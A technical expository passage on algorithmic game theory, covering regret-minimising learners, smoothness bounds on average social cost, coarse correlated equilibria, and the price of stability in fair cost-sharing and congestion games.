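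A smoothness proof cannot give a bound of 4/3 here. A smoothness inequality holds at every outcome, so it also holds on average when players randomise, and any bound derived from it covers mixed equilibria. The six-resource game is a game of parallel links, and its mixed equilibrium has a ratio of 3/2. Proofs of the 4/3 bound must therefore use a property that only pure equilibria have. One proof uses the fact that every pure equilibrium in these games minimises a potential function, a single function that changes by exactly a player's gain or loss when that player alone deviates.

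Where players choose from a continuous range, a weaker condition sometimes gives an exact bound that ordinary smoothness misses. Roughgarden and Schoppmann developed this "local smoothness" for congestion games in which players can divide their load among several routes. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) restates it for players who choose vectors. It replaces each player's full switch from $x_i$ to $y_i$ with the rate at which their cost changes as they start to move in that direction:

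$$\sum_i \nabla_i C_i(x)\cdot (y_i - x_i) \le \lambda\, C(y) - \kappa\, C(x).$$

At an equilibrium $x$ no small move lowers a player's cost, so the left-hand side is not negative. Hence $\kappa\,C(x) \le \lambda\,C(y)$, and the price of anarchy is at most $\lambda/\kappa$. The weaker condition gives bounds for fewer kinds of behaviour. Roughgarden and Schoppmann showed that these bounds extend to correlated equilibria, but in general not to coarse correlated equilibria.

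## From low regret to a bound on average cost

The three-line proof uses the equilibrium condition only to show that no player would gain by switching to their strategy in the optimum. Players who learn by repeated play can satisfy a version of this condition on average over many rounds, even if no single round is an equilibrium. Smoothness then bounds their average cost in much the same way.

### External regret

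Suppose the players repeat the same game for $T$ rounds, and let $s^t$ be the outcome in round $t$. Player $i$'s external regret is their total cost minus the cost of the best single strategy in hindsight:

$$R_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s^t) - \min_{s'_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s'_i, s^t_{-i}).$$

Suppose a commuter spent 50 hours on the road over 100 days. Crossing the bridge every day would have taken 45 hours in the same traffic, and no other fixed route would have been faster. The commuter's regret is 5 hours. This comparison keeps the other drivers' routes as they were, even though those drivers might have reacted to the change. Regret can be negative, because the commuter may change routes from day to day while the comparison uses the same route every day.

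A way of playing is no-regret if $R_i(T)/T$ tends to zero whatever the other players do. No deterministic rule is no-regret, including the rule of choosing the strategy with the lowest total cost so far, so a no-regret player has to randomise. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves this for payoffs, and the argument for costs is the same. An opponent who can predict the player's choice in each round makes that choice cost 1 and every other strategy cost 0, so the player's total cost is $T$. With $m$ strategies, at least one has a total cost of at most $T/m$, so the player's regret is at least $T(1-1/m)$.

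### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights. Every strategy starts with a weight of 1, and the player chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\eta c}$, where $c$ is what that strategy would have cost in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate.

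The following run uses three strategies, A, B and C, with $\eta = \ln 2$, so a cost of 1 halves a strategy's weight and a cost of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Round | Costs of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 |

After the first round the weights are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, and these determine the probabilities for the second round. Over the four rounds the player's expected cost is about 2.32. Always playing strategy B would have cost 1, and always playing either of the others would have cost 3, so the regret is about 1.32.

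To bound the regret over $T$ rounds, assume that costs lie between 0 and 1. Let $W_t$ be the total weight before round $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the player's expected cost in that round. The total weight shrinks by the average of $e^{-\eta c}$ under the player's probabilities. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding's for quantities between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le e^{-\eta \ell_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

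Let $L$ be the player's total expected cost and $L^*$ the total cost of the best fixed strategy. The initial weight is $m$, so the final weight is at most $m\,e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$. It is also at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, which is the final weight of the best strategy alone. Taking logarithms gives

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A player with a small learning rate is slow to abandon bad strategies, and one with a large learning rate overreacts to recent rounds. The bound is lowest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln m / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T \ln m/2}$. The bound on average regret therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

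This algorithm requires the cost of every strategy, but a driver usually observes only the cost of the route they took. In Hartline's remedy, the player occasionally picks a strategy at random. The player estimates the chosen strategy's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of having chosen that strategy, and assigns zero to the others. These estimates are correct on average, so the player can use them in multiplicative weights. Regret is larger, at most $2.63\sqrt{T m \ln m}$ in the best analysis that Hartline cites for this kind of algorithm.

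### The repeated-play theorem

Take a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game with $\mu<1$ and an optimal outcome $s^*$. Write $\bar C$ for the average social cost over the $T$ rounds. Player $i$'s regret compares their cost with that of every fixed strategy, including $s^*_i$. Hence

$$\sum_{t} C_i(s^t) \le \sum_{t} C_i(s^*_i, s^t_{-i}) + R_i(T).$$

Adding these inequalities over the players and dividing by $T$ gives

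$$\begin{aligned} \bar C &\le \frac1T \sum_{t}\sum_{i} C_i(s^*_i, s^t_{-i}) + \frac1T\sum_i R_i(T) \\ &\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \bar C + \frac1T\sum_i R_i(T). \end{aligned}$$

The second line applies smoothness to each round separately, since the inequality holds at every outcome. Rearranging gives

$$\bar C \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac1T\sum_i R_i(T).$$

If every player's average regret tends to zero, the last term vanishes and the robust price of anarchy bounds the average cost. When players randomise, the same derivation works with expected costs. Roughgarden points out that the theorem applies whenever regret is low, whichever learning algorithms the players use, and even if they use none. Players do not need to know the optimum, the other players' costs or even that they are in a game.

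Suppose 10 players with 4 strategies each play a congestion game with affine costs, scaled so that each player's cost in a round lies between 0 and 1. All the players use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds. Each player's regret is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \ln 4/2}$, or about 83.3, which is 0.0083 per round. The ten regrets sum to at most 0.083 per round, and dividing by $1-\mu = 2/3$ gives 0.125, so the average social cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum plus about 0.125.

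The extra term is small compared with the highest possible social cost, which is 10, but it matters more if the optimum is close to zero. A hundred times as many rounds would reduce the extra term to 0.0125. If the optimum is above about 4, the bound is useless because 2.5 times the optimum exceeds the highest possible social cost. The size of the extra term also depends on the regret guarantee. Hartline's simpler analysis of multiplicative weights would give about 0.35, and players who observe only their own costs would have a term of about 0.93.

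### Average play and coarse correlated equilibria

The theorem is closely related to the bound for coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose one of the first $T$ rounds is drawn at random. A player's expected cost is then their average cost over those rounds, and their expected cost from committing to a fixed strategy is that strategy's average cost in hindsight. The distribution of past play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret. If regrets are small but positive, the equilibrium condition holds up to a small error, so the distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as average regret vanishes, though it need not approach any particular equilibrium in the set.

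Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, proved a converse: for any coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret players produce it. Suppose its probabilities are all multiples of $1/K$. The players agree in advance on a list of $K$ outcomes in which each outcome appears as often as the equilibrium requires, and they play through the list again and again. If anyone departs from it, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. While everyone follows the list, complete passes through it produce no positive regret, by the definition of the equilibrium, and an incomplete pass adds only a bounded amount. After a departure, the ordinary algorithm keeps regret low. Each player is thus no-regret against any opponents, yet together they reproduce the chosen equilibrium. (Where the probabilities are irrational, rational ones can approximate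 them as closely as desired.)

For example, if the four players in the six-resource game cycle through the outcomes of its coarse correlated equilibrium, none of them has any regret, although each could do better with a rule such as "whenever I used resource 2, use resource 3 instead". External regret does not account for such rules, but a stronger measure called swap regret does. It compares a player's cost with the cost they would have incurred had they replaced each strategy, wherever they used it, with some other strategy. In this example, moving to the next resource every time would lower a player's average cost from 3/2 to 1, so swap regret is 1/2 per round. Play with vanishing swap regret approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Hartline explains how to build an algorithm with vanishing swap regret by running a separate external-regret algorithm for each strategy.

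Because the correspondence runs in both directions, a guarantee for all no-regret players has to cover the worst coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be far worse than any Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras show that in games with two players and two strategies each, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium costs at most twice as much as the worst Nash equilibrium, but that this ratio is unbounded once one player has a third strategy. Among the games they generated at random, many had a ratio of exactly 1, and the frequency of larger ratios fell quickly. Still, a bound proved only for Nash equilibria may not hold for learning players. A smoothness proof avoids this problem because its bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria.

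### The price of total anarchy

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues first proved bounds of this kind in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). They defined the price of total anarchy as the worst ratio of the average social cost of regret-minimising players to the optimal cost, with the ratio inverted when the objective is a welfare. It is never smaller than the price of anarchy, since players who repeat a Nash equilibrium have no regret. They showed that the two prices are equal in affine congestion games with the sum of costs as the objective, where both are 2.5, and in valid utility games, where both are 2. The two prices can differ widely when the objective is the load on the busiest link.

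Blum and colleagues contrast their result for valid utility games with earlier work by Goemans and colleagues on players who take turns making the move that is best at the time. With $k$ such players, welfare can be worse than the optimum by a factor of at least $k$. In the example that shows this, the players' average payoffs tend to zero as $k$ grows, although each player could secure a payoff of 1 in every round. Low regret rules out such payoffs, because a fixed strategy would have earned each player more.

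Some participants may not pursue their own interest. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including maliciously. Suppose $k$ regret-minimising firms and any number of Byzantine firms play a valid utility game. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the best welfare that the $k$ firms could achieve on their own. Blum and colleagues proved that average welfare is still at least $\mathrm{OPT}/2$ in the limit.

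The proof resembles the earlier one for equilibria. In each round, adding the $k$ firms' optimal locations to all the existing shops would bring welfare to at least $\mathrm{OPT}$, because extra shops never reduce it. By submodularity, the total gain is at most the sum of what each of the $k$ firms would earn by switching alone to its optimal locations. Hence

$$\mathrm{OPT} \le \text{current welfare} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(\text{firm } i\text{'s payoff after switching alone}\bigr).$$

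Low regret means that the firms' actual payoffs, averaged over the rounds, are at least about as large as these hypothetical ones. The actual payoffs never add up to more than the welfare. So $\mathrm{OPT}$ is at most twice the average welfare, plus a regret term that vanishes.

This guarantee holds because a Byzantine firm that opens a shop can take customers from others but cannot lower total welfare. In a congestion game, extra players can add as much load as they like. If a player's only resource has a cost equal to its load, $b$ Byzantine players raise that player's cost from 1 to $b+1$. Blum and colleagues note that in some games Byzantine players can make both social welfare and the payoffs of the regret-minimising players arbitrarily bad. The guarantee also compares welfare with what the $k$ firms could achieve alone, not with the optimum for everyone.

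### Approximate equilibria

The repeated-play theorem allows for regret as an absolute amount. It is sometimes more natural to suppose that players come within some percentage of their best fixed strategy. In an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma$, each player's expected cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times what any fixed strategy would cost them. Summing over the players and applying smoothness gives

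$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)] \le (1+\varepsilon)\bigl(\lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)]\bigr).$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives, provided that $\mu(1+\varepsilon) < 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)] \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1-\mu(1+\varepsilon)}\, C(s^*).$$

For affine congestion games, where $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, the bound simplifies to $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, the same as for approximate pure equilibria. It is 5 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 10 when $\varepsilon = 1$, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 2. The restriction to $\varepsilon < 2$ comes from the choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Roughgarden reports that Christodoulou and others found exact bounds for every $\varepsilon$ by choosing the two parameters separately for each value.

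Percentage errors arise when a best strategy is hard to compute. A firm choosing among thousands of combinations of locations may only be able to find one whose payoff is within a factor $\beta$ of the best. Blum and colleagues show that if such firms have low regret relative to $1/\beta$ of the best fixed payoff, the ratio for valid utility games becomes $1+\beta$ instead of 2.

### How fast the average approaches the bound

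An average regret of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible against an opponent who chooses costs to hurt the player. In a game where everyone learns, costs are more predictable, because the other players change their probabilities gradually. Syrgkanis and colleagues used this in 2015 to design "optimistic" algorithms, which predict the next round's costs from the latest ones.

For these algorithms, a player's regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of how much their costs change between rounds, minus a multiple of how much their own probabilities change. A player's costs change only when other players' probabilities change. If the learning rate is small enough, the subtracted terms cancel the added ones when we sum the bounds over all players, so the sum of the regrets stays below a constant however long play lasts. With $k$ players and $m$ strategies, the extra term in the repeated-play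 theorem is then of order $k^2 \ln m / T$.

The result requires all the players to use suitable algorithms. It also assumes that after each round they learn the expected cost of each strategy, averaged over the other players' probabilities. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning in Games* that players can rarely know these expected costs, and that with many players they would take too long to compute. They give the example of two players who each choose one of two bins, where each player's cost is the number of players in the chosen bin. If both start with equal probabilities, the expected costs of the bins are equal, so the players never change their probabilities. But the actual costs depend on the players' random choices, and regret measured by those costs varies by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$.

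Foster and colleagues found that ordinary multiplicative weights also converges quickly, using only actual costs, if one accepts a slightly worse factor in front of the optimum. With learning rate $\varepsilon$, the algorithm satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(\text{player's total cost}) \le (\text{total cost of any fixed strategy}) + \frac{\ln m}{\varepsilon}.$$

The error that usually grows with $T$ is now a small fraction of the player's own cost, and the remaining term does not depend on $T$. Repeating the derivation of the theorem with this inequality gives

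$$\bar C \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\, C(s^*) + \frac{k \ln m}{\varepsilon\,(1-\mu-\varepsilon)\,T}.$$

In the example with 10 players and 4 strategies, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives a bound of 2.70 times the optimum plus 0.045 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 2.5 times the optimum plus 0.125. The new bound is lower only if the optimum is below about 0.4. After a million rounds, the extra terms are 0.00045 and 0.0125, and the threshold falls to about 0.06. The faster rate is therefore most useful early on or when the optimum is small, while a smaller $\varepsilon$ is better over a long horizon.

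The optimistic algorithms of 2015 guaranteed each player a regret of order $T^{1/4}$. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) reduced this to order $\log T$ for a broad family of algorithms, and different players can use different members of the family. The method adjusts each player's learning rate during play, lowering it when the player is doing much better than every fixed strategy. If the other players behave adversarially, regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$.

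This improvement matters more for equilibrium than for social cost. The distance between average play and the set of coarse correlated equilibria depends on the largest individual regret, which is now much smaller, while the bound on social cost depends on the sum of the regrets, which was already constant in 2015. Soleymani and colleagues achieve both guarantees with the same learning rate, but the earlier analysis needed a different rate for each.

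### Players who come and go

The theorem assumes that the same players repeat the same game. In 2016 Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos studied games in which each player leaves with some probability after every round and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer may have different costs and strategies, so the optimum changes over time. Low regret against one fixed strategy is then not enough, because the strategy a player uses in the optimum may soon change.

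The players therefore need low regret against a benchmark that changes occasionally. But a single newcomer might change the optimal strategy of every other player. Lykouris and colleagues avoided this by comparing the players with a solution that is slightly worse than the optimum, by a factor $\rho$, but changes for only a few players at a time. Simple greedy methods produce such solutions in some games. In others, they come from algorithms designed for privacy, whose output depends only weakly on any one person's data.

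Foster and colleagues extended this result to a version of multiplicative weights that mixes in a little uniform randomness, so that no strategy's probability becomes too small to recover. Let $K$ be the expected total number of changes in the players' benchmark strategies. The average social cost is then at most

$$\frac{\rho\lambda}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\,\overline{\mathrm{OPT}} + \frac{k+K}{T}\cdot\frac{2\ln(mT)}{\varepsilon\,(1-\mu-\varepsilon)},$$

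where $\overline{\mathrm{OPT}}$ is the average optimal cost over the rounds.

The guarantee is useful only when turnover is slow. Suppose one player in the 10-player example is replaced every 1,000 rounds, and each replacement changes the benchmark for two players. Over 10,000 rounds the benchmarks change 20 times, and with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the extra term is about 2.1, out of a maximum social cost of 10. Without turnover, the term would be about 0.7. More rounds would not remove the effect of turnover, because the number of changes grows with $T$.

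### Averages, final states and dominated strategies

The theorem bounds the average cost over all rounds, and individual rounds can be much worse. Since costs are never negative, at most half the rounds can have a cost of twice the bound or more, but the last round may be one of them. Play also doesn't have to settle down. Blum and colleagues give an example in which sellers choose where to set up their stalls. One version has three sellers, two separate neighbourhoods of ten customers each, and one isolated customer. Every customer buys from the nearest stall, and sellers at the same place share their customers equally.

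Suppose the sellers rotate among the centres of the two neighbourhoods and the isolated spot. Each sells to 10, 10 and 1 customers in turn, an average of 7. A seller who always stayed at one centre would have it alone a third of the time and share it otherwise, for an average of about 6.7. No seller has positive regret, but no round is an equilibrium, because the seller at the isolated spot could move to a centre and sell to 5 customers instead of 1.

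Monnot and Piliouras show that if a congestion game has very many small players and costs rise at a bounded rate, every coarse correlated equilibrium puts most of its probability on outcomes in which nearly all players have little to gain by switching.

Low regret also does not rule out strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy costs less whatever the other players do. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that in some smooth games, no-regret players can use such strategies in every round while their average regret falls at the fast rate of $1/T$.

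In its congestion game, two players each choose one of two resources whose cost equals their load. They can also add a third resource, which only raises their cost by a fixed amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. Both players nevertheless add it in every round, and they alternate between the first two resources so that they never share one. Each player's cost is then $1+\delta$ per round. A player who had always used only the first resource would have shared it half the time, for an average cost of 3/2. This is more than $1+\delta$, so neither player has positive regret. The algorithms that produce this play are of the kind that Monnot and Piliouras constructed. The players follow a list fixed in advance, and switch to an ordinary algorithm if their costs ever differ from what they expect.

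The theorem's bound on social cost still holds in this game, even though the behaviour is plainly irrational. The players' summed cost is $1+\delta$ times the optimum, well within the limit of 5/2.

The algorithms are contrived, and are described in the theorem as "adversarially selected", but they achieve low regret, which is all that the repeated-play theorem assumes. Multiplicative weights would behave differently, because the weight of a strategy that includes the useless resource shrinks by an extra factor of $e^{-\eta\delta}$ in every round, relative to the same strategy without it, so the player soon stops using the resource. Ruling out such play requires a further assumption about how the players learn. Low swap regret would be enough in this game, because a player who left out the useless resource would save $\delta$ in every round.

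## Why several equilibria make the bound harder to read

The price of anarchy describes a game's worst equilibrium. It is the ratio the players actually get if the game has only one equilibrium and they reach it, but they may do far better if the game has several.

### Two links with shared costs

Suppose $k$ players each need to connect the same two points and can use either of two links. One link costs $1+\varepsilon$, for some small positive $\varepsilon$, and the other costs $k$. Players who use the same link split its cost equally, which is called fair cost sharing.

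If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays $(1+\varepsilon)/k$, and a player who moved to the expensive link alone would pay $k$. This is an equilibrium and the social optimum. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who moved to the cheap link alone would pay $1+\varepsilon$. So this is an equilibrium too, with a total cost of $k$. There are no other pure equilibria, because when players are split between the links, anyone on the expensive link pays more than 1 but would pay at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ after switching.

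The price of anarchy is therefore $k/(1+\varepsilon)$, or almost 100 for 100 players, although one of the two equilibria is optimal. The earlier bound of 5/2 does not apply, because here each user's cost for a link falls as more players join it.

No fair cost-sharing game does much worse. At equilibrium, no player pays more than they would by switching to their route in the optimal network. Even if no one shared that route with them, it would cost them at most as much as the whole optimal network. Summing over the $k$ players shows that the equilibrium costs at most $k$ times the optimum.

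In *The Curse of Simultaneity*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos regard the bad equilibrium as unnatural because all the players would have to choose the same expensive option. However, it still satisfies the equilibrium condition.

### The price of stability

The price of stability replaces the worst equilibrium with the best:

$$\mathrm{PoS}(G) = \frac{\min_{s \in \mathrm{Eq}(G)} C(s)}{C(s^*)}.$$

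In the two-link game, the price of stability is 1. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, motivates this measure with a network protocol that proposes a route to each user, who can accept it or choose another. The best equilibrium is the cheapest proposal that no user would reject.

They proved that the price of stability under fair cost sharing is at most $H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$ in any network. Let link $e$ cost $c_e$ and have $x_e$ users. The proof uses the potential function

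$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e c_e H_{x_e}, \qquad H_0 = 0.$$

A player who joins a link with $x$ users pays $c_e/(x+1)$, and the potential rises by the same amount. A player who leaves a link with $x$ users saves $c_e/x$, and the potential falls by that amount. So whenever one player changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost, even though the move also affects what others pay.

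On every link in use, $H_{x_e}$ lies between 1 and $H_k$. Hence $C(s) \le \Phi(s) \le H_k\,C(s)$ for every outcome $s$. Now start from the optimum $s^*$ and let players switch routes one at a time, whenever a switch lowers their own cost. Each switch lowers the potential, and there are finitely many outcomes, so the process must stop at a pure equilibrium $s$. There

$$C(s) \le \Phi(s) \le \Phi(s^*) \le H_k\, C(s^*).$$

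For 100 players, $H_k$ is about 5.2, so some equilibrium costs at most 5.2 times the optimum, even if another costs 100 times the optimum.

Anshelevich and colleagues also gave a game that approaches the bound. The players start from a common source and have different destinations. Player $i$ can use a private link that costs $1/i$ or a common link that costs $1+\varepsilon$ and leads on to every destination for free. At the optimum everyone uses the common link and pays $(1+\varepsilon)/k$. Player $k$'s private link costs slightly less, so player $k$ switches to it. The others now pay $(1+\varepsilon)/(k-1)$, which makes player $k-1$ switch too, and so on. In the only equilibrium everyone uses a private link, at a total cost of $H_k$. Because there is only one equilibrium, the price of anarchy equals the price of stability, and both approach $H_k$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

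This can happen only when the players have different options. The lecture notes for the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) show that the price of stability is 1 when all players choose from the same strategies, because they can all take the cheapest one together.

The worst price of stability also depends on the direction of the links. If two players can use every link in both directions and want to reach the same point $s$, it is 4/3, below $H_2 = 3/2$. Suppose each player has a direct link to $s$ that costs 2, and a link between the players costs $1+\varepsilon$. The cheapest network uses one direct link and the link between the players, and costs $3+\varepsilon$. But the player without a direct link would pay $1 + (1+\varepsilon)$ and prefers to pay 2 for their own, so the cheapest equilibrium costs 4. The ratio approaches 4/3 as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

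The potential argument also works when costs rise with load. For affine costs $ax+b$, each resource contributes $\tfrac12 a x(x+1) + bx$ to the potential, which is between half its social cost and its full social cost. The price of stability is therefore at most 2, compared with a price of anarchy of 5/2. The three-player game that attains 5/2 also has an optimal equilibrium, in which all players use their small sets of resources. Each player's cost is then 2, and switching to their large set would raise it to 6.

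The argument fails if players split a link's cost in proportion to their weights, such as the amount of traffic they send. These games may not have a potential function that tracks each player's savings, and Anshelevich and colleagues found examples in which even the best equilibrium costs on the order of $k$ times as much as the optimum.

### Wide and narrow sets of equilibria

Widening the set of equilibria never lowers the price of anarchy, and it never raises the price of stability. The Bonn notes express this as a chain of inequalities, which, for games that have a pure equilibrium, runs

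$$1 \le \mathrm{PoS}_{\text{coarse}} \le \mathrm{PoS}_{\text{corr}} \le \mathrm{PoS}_{\text{mixed}} \le \mathrm{PoS}_{\text{pure}} \le \mathrm{PoA}_{\text{pure}} \le \mathrm{PoA}_{\text{mixed}} \le \mathrm{PoA}_{\text{corr}} \le \mathrm{PoA}_{\text{coarse}}.$$

A bound for pure equilibria assumes that the players have coordinated on one of them. Roughgarden lists failure to coordinate as one reason players might not reach a pure equilibrium. In the two-link game, if one player expects everyone to use the expensive link and the rest expect everyone to use the cheap one, the players pay for both links. The total, $k+1+\varepsilon$, is higher than in either pure equilibrium. A bound for coarse correlated equilibria requires only that players have low regret, but it must cover more outcomes.

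On parallel links with affine costs, the weaker assumption can raise the worst-case ratio. The price of anarchy there is at most 4/3 for pure equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium of the six-resource game has a ratio of 3/2. With $n$ players and $n$ links of the same kind, uniform random choice gives each player an expected cost of $1 + (n-1)/n$ instead of 1, so the ratio is $2 - 1/n$, which approaches 2 as $n$ grows. Over a tight class, such as all affine congestion games, the worst-case ratio is the same for pure and mixed equilibria.

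### Negligible drivers and a unique cost

In road networks with negligible drivers, all equilibria have the same cost, so the two prices coincide. Lecture slides from ICTS, a research centre in Bangalore, credit the result to Beckmann in 1956. If road $e$ has traffic $x_e$ and takes time $\ell_e(x_e)$, the potential is

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} \ell_e(u)\, du .$$

Moving a little traffic from one route to another changes $\Phi$ at a rate equal to the difference between their travel times, so at a minimum of $\Phi$, no driver can switch to a faster route. Travel times never fall as traffic grows, so $\Phi$ is convex and every equilibrium is a global minimum.

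Suppose two traffic patterns both minimise $\Phi$. By convexity, $\Phi$ is constant along the straight line between them. Each road's term is convex, so the sum can be constant only if every term is linear on that line. Each road's travel time is therefore the same in both patterns. Every driver also has the same travel time in both, so the total is the same.

In Pigou's example, with a share $x$ of the traffic on the narrow road, the potential is $x^2/2 + 1 - x$. It is lowest at $x=1$, the only equilibrium, so the ratio of 4/3 is a prediction for these two roads if drivers settle into equilibrium. The same ratio is a worst-case bound for all networks with affine travel times, and many of them have a lower ratio.

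With finitely many players, the potential is defined only at whole-number loads, and an outcome can fail to minimise the potential even when no player can gain by switching alone. Part of the earlier result still holds for the best equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that if all players start from the same point and their only costs are delays, the price of stability is at most the ratio for drivers who each make up a negligible share of the traffic, which is 4/3 for affine delays.

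### Potential minimisers, strong equilibria and taking turns

Another way to narrow the range is to exclude some equilibria as implausible, for example by keeping only those that minimise the potential. In the two-link game the potential is $(1+\varepsilon)H_k$ when everyone uses the cheap link and $kH_k$ when everyone uses the expensive one, so only the good equilibrium minimises it. In any fair cost-sharing game, a potential minimiser has at most the potential of the optimum, so its cost is at most $H_k$ times the optimal cost.

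Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) note in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* that this set is relevant to noisy learning processes that converge to a potential minimiser. But these processes can converge very slowly. Paes Leme and colleagues report a result by Balcan and others that in some cost-sharing games with $n$ players, no noisy process of this kind brings the ratio below $n/\log n$ in a polynomial number of steps.

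A potential minimiser also need not be the best equilibrium. *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network Design Games* (2014) used potential minimisers to improve the bound on the price of stability for two-way links from $H_n$ to $H_{n/2}$, but noted that this method cannot give a bound that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log\log n}$.

A strong equilibrium is an outcome from which no group of players can deviate together so that every member gains. The bad equilibrium of the two-link game is not strong, since all $k$ players could move together to the cheap link and each reduce their payment from 1 to $(1+\varepsilon)/k$.

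In fair cost sharing, every strong equilibrium $s$ costs at most $H_k$ times as much as the optimum $s^*$. If all $k$ players moved to $s^*$ together, at least one would not gain. We call that player $k$. If the other $k-1$ players made the same move while player $k$ stayed put, at least one of them would not gain either, and we call that one player $k-1$. Repeating this shows that player $i$'s cost in $s$ is at most what they would pay in $s^*$ if only players 1 to $i$ were there, because anyone else on their links could only reduce their share. If the players are added to $s^*$ in order, each one's payment on joining equals the resulting rise in the potential, so these payments sum to $\Phi(s^*)$, which is at most $H_k\,C(s^*)$.

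This bound is exact, because the only equilibrium of the game with private links is also strong. The notes for the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2018) point out that when all players choose from the same strategies, the strong equilibria are exactly the optimal outcomes, but that other cost-sharing games may have no strong equilibrium. Strong equilibrium also assumes that groups can organise a joint move, a much stronger assumption than individual self-interest.

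Paes Leme and colleagues instead let the players choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices and anticipating the later ones. In the two-link game, the last player will join the cheap link if the others are there, and every earlier player can count on this.

The argument extends to games in which each player picks one machine from a personal list and the users of a machine split its cost. Consider the machine with the lowest cost per player when everyone who can use it does so. Those players will choose it, since no other machine could cost them less and they can rely on one another to do the same. Repeating this step for the remaining players gives a unique outcome if there are no ties, whatever the order of play. The ratio falls from as much as $n$ to order $\log n$.

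This result requires foresight. Suppose each of $n$ players has a private machine that costs 1, and all can share a machine that costs $1+\varepsilon$. Players who looked only at current prices would each choose their private machine, for a total cost of $n$.

Taking turns helps less in other games. When jobs choose among machines that process them at different speeds, and the social cost is the makespan (the load of the busiest machine), the ordinary price of anarchy is unbounded even for two jobs and two machines. Sequential play makes it finite for any fixed numbers of jobs and machines, but it can still be as large as the number of jobs. Computing the sequential outcome is also intractable in general for these games and for congestion games. In a game where passengers choose between buses, *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy and Stability in Sequential Transportation Games* (2020)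 found that even the best sequential equilibrium can have an arbitrarily high social cost if distances can violate the triangle inequality.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose one system is the two-link game with 10 players, and another always reaches a single equilibrium with twice the optimal cost. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, their prices of anarchy are 10 and 2. But if the players in the first system reach the bad equilibrium with probability $p$ and the good one otherwise, its expected ratio is $1 + 9p$, which is below 2 when $p < 1/9$. We can't compute $p$ from the price of anarchy or the price of stability.

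Designers who minimise the price of anarchy can make the best equilibrium worse. Chandan and colleagues studied taxes on the resources of a congestion game, where the tax on each resource depends only on that resource's cost function and does not count towards the social cost. For affine costs, the taxes that minimise the price of anarchy reduce it from 2.5 to about 2.012, but they raise the price of stability to the same value, from at most 2 without taxes. Under such taxes, the two prices are equal for any class of convex, nondecreasing costs.

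Taxes equal to the marginal cost each player imposes on the others reduce the price of stability to 1 but give a price of anarchy above 2.012. Some comparisons are clear-cut, since Chandan and colleagues also show that, for affine and for quadratic costs, some taxes lower both prices compared with no taxes.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, found the same conflict in games where each player picks one resource and welfare is the total value of the resources picked by at least one player. The designer decides what fraction $f(j)$ of a resource's value each player receives when $j$ players pick it. Two small games, with $f(1)=1$, show how the conflict arises.

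In the first game, player 1 can choose $a$ or $b$, each worth 1, and player 2 can choose $b$ or $c$, where $c$ is worth nothing. If $f(2)=0$, so that players who choose the same option get nothing from it, then player 1 taking $b$ and player 2 taking $c$ is an equilibrium, with welfare 1 instead of 2. If $f(2)=1/2$, player 2 would join player 1 on $b$ and player 1 would then move to $a$, so only the optimal equilibrium remains.

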